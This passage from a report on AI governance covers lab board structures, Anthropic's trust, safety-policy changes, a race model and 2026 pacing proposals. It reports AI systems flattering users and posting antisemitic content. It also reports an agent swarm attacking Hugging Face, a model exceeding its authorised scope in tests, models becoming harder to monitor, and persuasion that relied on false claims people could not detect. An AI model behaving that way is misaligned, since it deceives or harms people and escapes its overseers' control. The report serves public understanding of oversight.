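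Raghavan himself has since questioned how bad monoculture is. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that it makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere, and they find no decisive objection to it in general. The simulation gives their view some support. A firm with a vacancy keeps making offers until someone accepts, so a shared model can change who gets the jobs without reducing the number of people hired. But a bank doesn't have to make a set number of loans, so a shared model could reduce how many people get one, and when ten hospitals share a wrong diagnosis, no other patient gains from the mistake.

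### How much a model can change minds

A slanted chatbot matters more if conversations with it change what people believe. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at Oxford or Britain's AISI, measured this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI or a human persuader. The exchange typically lasted about 14 minutes.

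The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points more than a chat about a neutral subject. Elite debaters, who had researched the issues and could win £1,000, moved it by 8.3 points. After they practised against the AI and studied its methods, they moved it by 9.7 points, an improvement that could be due to chance. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence.

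Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and pace, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.

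When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations in the fourth experiment. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but regular users have hundreds, and nobody yet knows whether the effects add up. The researchers had also told the AI to argue for one side, and the participants were paid and had agreed to take part. A slant in a chatbot's ordinary answers probably persuades less, though it is also harder to notice.

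Hackenburg and colleagues point out that persuasive AI could give power to its suppliers even if everyone had equal access, because suppliers can decide which positions their models argue for. They add that it could also spread influence more widely, since a small charity could afford persuasion that only rich organisations can buy now.

### Switching, publishing and repairing

Users who dislike a change can move to a rival, which gives a lab a reason to listen to complaints. But they have to notice the change first, and the people who tried the flattering GPT-4o liked it. If users prefer flattery, competition might even reward it. Switching also doesn't help a loan applicant, who doesn't choose the bank's model, or people with Jewish surnames who saw Grok's posts on X without having asked it anything. Such harm falls on people other than the model's users, while most of the people ChatGPT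 flattered were its users.

Publishing a chatbot's instructions lets outsiders check some changes. On 8 July, Fortune (2025) reported that Grok's new prompt included an instruction to assume that some media information was biased. The Times could run its test because it had xAI's old prompts. But published instructions cover only one layer of the system. ChatGPT's flattery came from training, and no published instruction called for Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts. According to xAI, the antisemitic posts resulted from outdated instructions that other code had reintroduced, so someone reading the current prompt might not have found those instructions.

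A single provider can also fix a fault for everyone at once. OpenAI fixed its fault in less than a week, and xAI's antisemitic update lasted less than a day. If ten companies had each built their own chatbot with a similar flaw, ten teams would have had to find and fix it. For ordinary errors, this is a strong argument in favour of a few central providers.

The argument that central control lets a company remove faults overnight is much weaker when the owner wants the change. Musk described replacing an answer he disliked as a fix, and a company can install a preference as quickly as it can remove a fault. A preference hidden in a model's training would be even harder to find than one in its prompt.

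A quick repair does not prevent the next fault either. In March 2026, ten months after xAI promised a monitoring team, X was again investigating Grok for racist posts, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026), a machine-written incident summary.

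## OpenAI's board and Anthropic's trust: checks inside the companies

An owner can change a chatbot overnight if nobody inside the company can stop him. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to prevent this by giving power over the business to people who have a duty to humanity as well as to investors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call these people "guardians". Outsiders do not choose the guardians, so the public depends on their judgement as well as on their power.

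### OpenAI's original design

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors. Donations could not pay for the research it planned, so in 2019 the board moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, beginning with $1 billion from Microsoft. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission. That mission was to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and make sure it benefited everyone.

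The subsidiary also capped investors' profits at a multiple of their investment. For the first investors the multiple was 100, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get the rest. A cap that high did little to reduce everyday commercial pressure, because an investor hoping for a hundredfold return still wants growth. The cap mattered mainly if AGI made OpenAI richer than any company before it. OpenAI warned investors that they could lose everything and advised them to invest "in the spirit of a donation".

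### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They gave one reason in their public statement, that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, the chairman, resigned in protest. Microsoft, which owned 49 percent of the subsidiary, had only a few minutes' notice.

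Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that letting the company collapse could not be their duty. One director replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission, which was a fair reading of the board's rules.

The board held out over the weekend and hired a new chief executive, Emmett Shear. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. The directors gave in on 22 November, and Altman returned as chief executive. D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

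### Why the board lost

The directors kept their legal powers throughout those five days. They lost because OpenAI's value lay in its staff, and Microsoft had the money and computing power to employ nearly all of them. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* points out that many employees also held valuable shares in OpenAI, and quotes the New York Times' conclusion that "AI belongs to the capitalists now". On this view the board was too weak, and any board that seriously threatened the investors would also have lost.

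Fried and Reiter think the guardians did too much. The directors came close to wiping out the investors and, if their aim was a safer OpenAI, they also set it back. Altman stayed, while Sutskever and other safety-minded researchers eventually left, some to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with guardians whose mission conflicts so sharply with investors' interests: OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's. At Ben & Jerry's, the guardians' intervention also backfired. Its independent directors tried in 2021 to end sales of its ice cream by an Israeli licensee, but the parent company, Unilever, bypassed them and gave the licensee everything it needed to sell there permanently.

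The evidence that the OpenAI directors damaged their own cause is weaker than the evidence that they endangered investors. The researchers might have left anyway, and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if the board had kept quiet. The sample is also only two failures, and one of them was at an ice cream company.

The directors made some avoidable mistakes. They gave the staff almost no explanation and Microsoft no time to prepare, so Altman's supporters could give their account first. A better-prepared board might have kept more employees on its side, though it would still have been asking them to risk their shares.

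The dispute may not have been about safety. Some directors reportedly thought Altman was commercialising products too quickly and hiding things from them, and the board had learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. Personal friction may also have contributed. The board removed Altman but did not try to stop a model, so the crisis shows little about whether a board could delay a release, which would be a much smaller shock to the staff. Toner and McCauley concluded more broadly in The Economist in 2024 that AI firms must not govern themselves.

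### The 2025 recapitalisation

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control and the cap on profits. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it does most of its work, could object because they had authority over the nonprofit. After talks with them, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge, and the new structure took effect on 28 October 2025.

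The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group, and a right to more shares if the company reached a certain valuation. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and other investors and employees hold the remaining 47 percent. The cap on profits disappeared. The Foundation controls the company despite its minority stake because it alone appoints the directors. It can also remove them and veto both changes to the company's mission and certain major transactions. Other shareholders can remove at most a third of the directors in any 12 months, and only with two-thirds of the votes the Foundation does not hold.

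The attorneys general attached further conditions, which Fried and Reiter describe using the official letters and the company's charter. Most of the company's directors must be independent of management. On safety and security, the directors "must solely consider the Mission" and not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to add safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own danger thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

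This committee has more direct power over a model than any other body described here, but its power has gaps. The conditions mention halting releases, while most of the activity in the Hugging Face intrusion came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. To stop that test, the committee would have had to know about the danger and use its more general authority to require safety measures. OpenAI's incident leaders misjudged the early warnings, so a committee of part-time directors could easily have done so too.

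The committee also has little independence from the company. Nearly all the Foundation's directors sit on the company's board, so as Foundation directors they supervise themselves. The Foundation's directors, including Altman, choose their own successors. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, writes that Altman selected the current board. That is slightly overstated, since D'Angelo was one of the four directors who dismissed him.

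Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, had also challenged the change of structure. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaking a founding agreement, dropped his first lawsuit in June 2024 and filed a similar one that August. Gioino reports that a federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026.

Among outsiders, the attorneys general still have the clearest power to enforce the new arrangement. They can intervene if the Foundation keeps directors who act against the mission or if the safety committee neglects its job. Rob Bonta, whose California office negotiated some of these terms, has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Fried doubts that the terms are permanent. He told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of a stock-market listing, he would not be surprised if the company asked for changes.

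### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs). Directors of a PBC must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Neither the statute nor case law establishes how to weigh these when they conflict.

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status mainly gives directors the freedom to sacrifice profits for the public good openly and on a large scale. Directors of an ordinary company can get away with this only if they do it modestly or occasionally. A PBC director who votes to shelve a lucrative model is therefore much safer from a shareholder lawsuit.

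Anthropic's charter gives a director grounds to argue for a pause, but it does far less to compel a director who would prefer to release the model. It commits the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", a wording that Willison (2026) found in every version after the first. A director who wanted to hurry could cite the same phrase, on the theory that humanity is better off if a careful lab stays ahead.

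Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and Delaware requires them to own at least 2 percent of the company. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, they need only 2 percent or $2 million in shares, whichever is less. In a private company worth $500 billion, a 2 percent stake would cost $10 billion. Anthropic's listing lowered its threshold to $2 million, less than two millionths of the company's value of over $1.4 trillion. But Delaware law still protects directors' decisions if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, and the decision was not so bad that no sensible person would approve it.

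Hugging Face was clearly among those materially affected by OpenAI's conduct in July, but it could not have sued under this law, because PBC directors owe no duty that affected outsiders can enforce themselves. Outsiders harmed by a PBC can hope that its directors will consider their interests, but PBC status gives them no remedy if the directors don't.

A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up its status in Nevada the year before. OpenAI could not do the same without the Foundation's consent.

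### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI and designed the company with this problem in mind from the start. In 2023 they created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no Anthropic stock. Anthropic chose the first trustees and said that the trustees would elect their successors. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, and the members include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke.

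The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Trust-appointed directors first became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, as the business ethicist Ewan Kingston noted in a forum discussion. The trustees do not run the company and, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. If they thought a model was too dangerous, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they had appointed, and those directors would then have to overrule or dismiss him. That could take weeks, whereas Anthropic switched off Fable 5 the same evening the US government objected to it.

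Investors have been able to overrule the trust from the beginning. Before the listing, one route in Anthropic's certificate required 85 percent of the voting power outside the trust, and another combined separate majorities among different groups of shareholders, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Fried calls this a "kill switch" and considers it the best feature of the design. Fried argues that trustees who know investors can remove them will push the company in a safer direction without provoking a crisis like OpenAI's. AI Lab Watch considers the same provision the main weakness, since Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked.

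Trustees whom investors can remove cannot defy those investors for long. OpenAI's directors in 2023 were safe from removal by investors, but the trade-off was that nobody outside the board could correct them if they were wrong.

### What the listing documents changed

Anthropic's founders gained much more power under its 2026 prospectus, before the company sold shares to the public. A new entity called Founder LLC holds one share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many other shares Anthropic issues. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use that share, so four can normally decide. Amodei owns about 2 percent of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, and the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* show that the other six each own almost the same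 amount. Together, the founders have a majority of the votes with roughly 14 percent of the shares.

These votes do not elect the directors the trust appoints, but the founders have gained some influence over those seats too. Fried told the New York Times that a founder-controlled board committee can help to overrule one of the trust's four appointments (reprinted in The Irish Times as *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026). The board has seven seats, so the trust is sure of only three and needs the fourth for a majority. Fried called the trust "watered down" but did not think the changes had fundamentally altered how Anthropic is governed.

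The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is more pessimistic and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have a special class of shares for certain votes, held almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Anthropic's staff would therefore have a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat the board in 2023. Employees whose votes depend on stock they have promised to give away may care less about its price, though.

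The founders' control can end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the special share without payment, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The trust would keep its right to appoint directors and probably become the strongest force in the company. Until then, the trust matters mainly if the founders disagree among themselves or do something the trustees cannot accept.

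Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq classes the company as a "controlled company" and excuses it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. By contrast, a board committee on safety and risk consists of two people from outside management, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell.

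### Founder control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

The other large American labs belong to companies without such checks. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 percent of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half at Alphabet, Google's parent, through shares that carry ten votes each. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure and failed to get one. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, gave Musk voting control when it went public this year.

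A founder with that much control can ignore investors who want a model released early, which helps safety if he is cautious, but he can also ignore investors who want more caution. Shareholders who raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings could not outvote Zuckerberg. The company resisted them for years, and in August it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the subject, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

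Anthropic spreads the same kind of power among seven people, so Amodei needs at least some of his colleagues to agree with him. This protects against one person's whims, but less well against a mistaken belief shared by all seven, who have worked closely together since before Anthropic existed. In the article that The Irish Times reprinted, Glenn Davis, who heads the Council of Institutional Investors, said that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves".

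### Whether guardians make a difference

Insiders sometimes defend these arrangements strongly. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, expects the company to choose safety over profit and thought this might put off some investors. He approves of that priority, which makes him sympathetic to the company, but he also saw how it made decisions. An oversight body's influence may be hard to see from outside. Managers who expect a safety committee to block a release have a reason to delay it themselves, and the public would then hear only that the managers were careful. The public would hear the same thing if the committee were powerless and the managers chose to be careful on their own.

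Competition limits what even a strong guardian can achieve. Fried and Reiter argue that if only one or two labs have guardians, the others will rush to take whatever business those labs give up. Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, both left to found companies, and neither adopted a guardian structure. Halting a release would still prevent any harm that model would have done. An expert quoted by Hinks (2023), in *Avoiding AI catastrophe is ‘beyond corporate governance’*, thought it inevitable that catastrophic risks would need public governance instead.

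None of the bodies below has publicly used its formal powers to stop a model. Management announced the pauses and withheld releases of 2026.

| Body | Formal powers | Known use to stop a training run or release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Appoints and can remove the company's directors; can veto changes to the mission and some major deals | None. Its predecessor dismissed Altman in 2023 |
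| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards and halt releases | None |
| Attorneys general of Delaware and California | Can intervene if OpenAI breaks the conditions of 2025 | None |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with limits on one seat | None |
| Anthropic's Founder LLC | Casts 50.1 percent of general shareholder votes | None |
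| Controlling founders of Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX | Can decide most shareholder votes, including the election of directors | None by shareholder vote |

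## The 2026 proposals to slow down together, and the race they answer

A company's board or trust has no power over rival companies. Anthropic gave that problem as its main reason for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, in February 2026. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to meet a stricter standard of safeguards if a model reached a certain level of danger. If it could not do so in time, it would pause development and release, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

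The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that pledge. It separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. Developers with weaker protections would carry on and set the pace, while the careful one would fall behind and lose much of its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told Time it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

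Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. The danger levels had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. A single company might also be unable to build some of the strictest safeguards, such as security that could keep out the world's most capable state hackers.

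The old policy pushed Anthropic to build classifiers that block help with biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. But Anthropic could meet those early requirements without too much difficulty, and it withdrew the promise before reaching the levels at which keeping it might have hurt the company. A board member defended the new flexibility as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would later want to steer towards the Sirens, and critics feared roughly the same of a lab under commercial pressure.

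Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it may miss, and reports on its models' risks every three to six months. Some of its commitments apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. By 8 July Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled how far the fear of losing can push a team to neglect safety. *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so every precaution slows it down.

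The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster. Every team values a disaster at 0, its own safe win at 1, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, enmity is 1, and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can win by cutting its own to just under 0.2. It then has almost a 20 percent chance of a safe win, which it prefers to letting the leader win. The leader must therefore cut its safety level to 0.3. The second team could then win only by abandoning all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster, so it has nothing to gain.

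More generally, let the leader's safety level be *s*, its lead be Δ, and enmity be *e*. The second team's expected payoff is *s* − Δ if it overtakes and *s*(1 − *e*) if it does not. These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best team and the second best is 1/(*n* + 1). With an enmity of 1, the average risk of disaster is therefore 1 − 1/(*n* + 1), or two-thirds for two teams and five-sixths for five. The paper's formulas give these risks under other conditions:

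| Conditions | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities known, enmity 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Capabilities known, enmity 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| Nobody knows any team's capability, enmity 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Capabilities known and spread from 0 to 3, enmity 1 | 30% | 54% |

With five teams, halving enmity reduces the risk about as much as removing three of the teams, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a safer race without a monopoly. The risk also falls when skill varies more, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins. Surprisingly, the risk rises when teams learn how capable they and their rivals are.

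The direction of these effects is more useful than the percentages, which are not forecasts. The model assumes a single race with one winner, no regulator, and teams that cannot make binding agreements. Real labs release one AI system after another, and the lead often changes hands. A close race between labs is good for customers, but in this model it is also when the leader is most likely to lose by being careful.

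Amodei disputes the assumption that safety only slows a company down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, attracting staff partly offsets the burden of some precautions. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for a leading company, which also speeds up the whole field.

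### When nobody wants a race

Even if all labs cared only about the common good, they could still make a dangerous decision too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of well-meaning people, any of whom can take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, the one who most underestimates the harm is the most likely to go ahead.

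Suppose several labs each have a model that would be a mistake to release, and each lab has a 10 percent chance of releasing it. With three labs, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. With ten labs, it is 65 percent. The calculation assumes the labs make their mistakes independently, so it overstates the danger if they rely on the same tests and tend to make the same mistakes.

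Requiring every lab to agree to a release would create the opposite problem. If the release would be good for the world, and each of ten labs has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting, at least one will block it 65 percent of the time. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone, and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not support their principle. Reformers and inventors have often gone ahead without general consent.

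Taken alone, both calculations favour a single developer, because a lab without rivals has no race to win and nobody else can release its model. But in the race model, success means only that the AI did not cause a disaster. It does not depend on what the winner then does with the AI, or to whom.

Adding that danger can reverse the conclusion. In a made-up example, five labs together carry a 20 percent risk of a disaster and a single lab carries a 5 percent risk. If the single lab also has a 25 percent chance of using its unrivalled power against the public, the chance of a disaster or an abuse of power is about 29 percent. Nobody has reliable numbers for these risks, but someone who worries about both dangers has reason to look for a way to slow several labs down without merging them, as the 2026 proposals tried to do.

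### From pauses to a plan

Lab employees published an open letter on pacing in July. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August, then in September paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. It later said this came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

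In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. He had changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of badly behaved agents could do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

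He had thought a pause made little sense when campaigners proposed one in 2023. The models of that time could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. By 2026 researchers had models that misbehaved in ways worth studying, and he thought another year or two of this research could greatly reduce the risk.

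The plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each lab lets independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

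Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed. An embedded evaluator can watch a model's training as well as test the finished product. Amodei cites the precedent of bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work alongside the staff they oversee. Permanent access would clearly improve on METR's short visit to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that neither lab has fully delivered it, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. A review that METR published in November illustrates the difficulty. Anthropic let its researchers examine internal data and interview staff, and they estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model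 over safety concerns*. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan site.

In the race model, better information about capability makes the race more dangerous when nobody can make a binding agreement. Such openness could therefore make the race worse if evaluators mainly reveal how far ahead a rival is, but evaluators who confirm that a rival is keeping its promises make agreements possible.

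### Amodei's five principles

In late November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) recalled the report after both companies published new proposals on 30 November, and noted that Amodei had confirmed part of it. He disclosed that Anthropic had pushed back its schedule for releasing frontier models, but did not confirm how many of its staff held these views.

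Amodei's second essay sets out five principles for a law and lists what Anthropic has done voluntarily.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before a lab trains an advanced model or uses it internally, as well as before release | Assesses more powerful training runs in advance, with its own Responsible Scaling Officer signing off |
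| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with power to block unsafe models | Holds back new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse |
| Embedded evaluators | Access like an employee's at every frontier lab | Has begun working with them |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successors | Waits 14 days |
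| Pacing | Power to block training or use of models whose capabilities outrun their safeguards | Has delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better alignment (making a model behave as its makers intend) and better protection against theft. He said he would extend the delay if progress was too slow by January. Six weeks is about a third of a four-month lead, so the delay is a real concession if Anthropic would otherwise have started on time.

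It also fits the race model fairly well. In February Anthropic declined to promise an open-ended pause, and in November it gave up an amount of time it could probably spare. Amodei says the company had already lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos earlier in the year. Each time, the company could choose how much of its lead to give up for the sake of caution, and its rivals could then decide whether to use the time to catch up.

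Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If each model needs its predecessor's help and takes 30 days to build, a lab could produce about 12 generations a year. A 60-day wait would reduce that to four, while Anthropic's own 14-day wait would still allow about eight. If each generation took 180 days to build, the 60-day wait would only reduce the number from two to one and a half. The rule would therefore restrain a lab most when self-improvement was fastest.

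A waiting period for new models has an obvious gap. Anthropic still uses the new model for safety work during its own 14-day wait, and a lab can often learn from the same experiment how to make a model both safer and more capable, so somebody has to decide which projects count as safety work. Older models could also keep speeding up research while the new one was held back.

Anthropic's February policy defined a high level of concern as the point at which a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled, but it used a later baseline, and much but not all of the increase came from AI. The finding therefore doesn't show that a model has crossed the threshold, but it suggests that the threshold is not far off. Anthropic wrote that it could not on its own guarantee the safety of models beyond that threshold.

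### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people, whereas Amodei's waiting period limits how fast it can improve. They want these limits even for AI that does exactly what its makers intend, because people may be unable to control something they cannot understand. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and as people become more capable.

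They also want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. OpenAI proposes setting the thresholds using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better.

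Perplexity is easy to calculate and needs no human judge, but it's a poor measure of danger by itself. Labs can compare results only if they use the same text and count its tokens the same way. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at hacking without making it much better at predicting text, so a lab could stay within a perplexity limit while its agents became more dangerous.

OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing. Its models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. The company has promised to publish its progress on perplexity, although the figures are commercially sensitive. It also says every frontier lab should be willing to give up superintelligence if building it would mean surrendering human control.

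OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. Such a lab has to guess how cautious it can be without falling behind, much as labs do in the race model. Amodei proposes a law to address this. Altman and Brockman call for shared standards among developers, but their essay specifies fewer details.

Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis made a vaguer statement the same day, endorsing the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

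### Can anyone check a pause?

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see the real one. Anthropic also decides when the safety work is good enough. In October, its share prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month, so investors could already have read what the November essay presented as new.

The prospectus also counts in Anthropic's favour. False statements to investors carry legal penalties, so even the sceptical Tech Trenches believes that the company moved something. But Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. A product manager at Anthropic told CNBC that the company had called for "pacing, not pausing". That is accurate, but it also means that customers could easily miss any pacing.

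An embedded evaluator with access to training schedules could confirm both the delay and the 14-day wait. Without one, outsiders would have trouble telling a deliberate slowdown from technical trouble.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of agreeing to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs say this reduces the value of their subscriptions, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

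The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis each publicly supported Amodei's proposals within hours on 12 September. A court could treat an invitation and three acceptances as an agreement. But executives who say that an industry should slow down have not necessarily promised one another to do so, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol within minutes of Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The plaintiffs would also have to show what better product they would have received for their money.

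Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as a way to keep structures safe. The court held that the law does not let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that the labs need not wait for an antitrust exemption to start work. Each position makes sense for a different part of the plan. A lab can admit evaluators or delay its own model without making any agreement with its competitors, but four labs that fix a common speed limit in private would take a much larger legal risk.

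The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also objects to companies controlling safety through "private self-serving agreements". Amodei's November proposal partly meets that objection. It would give the decisions to public agencies or to testers they license, and companies that obey a law do not need an agreement with one another.

### Entrenchment and regulatory capture

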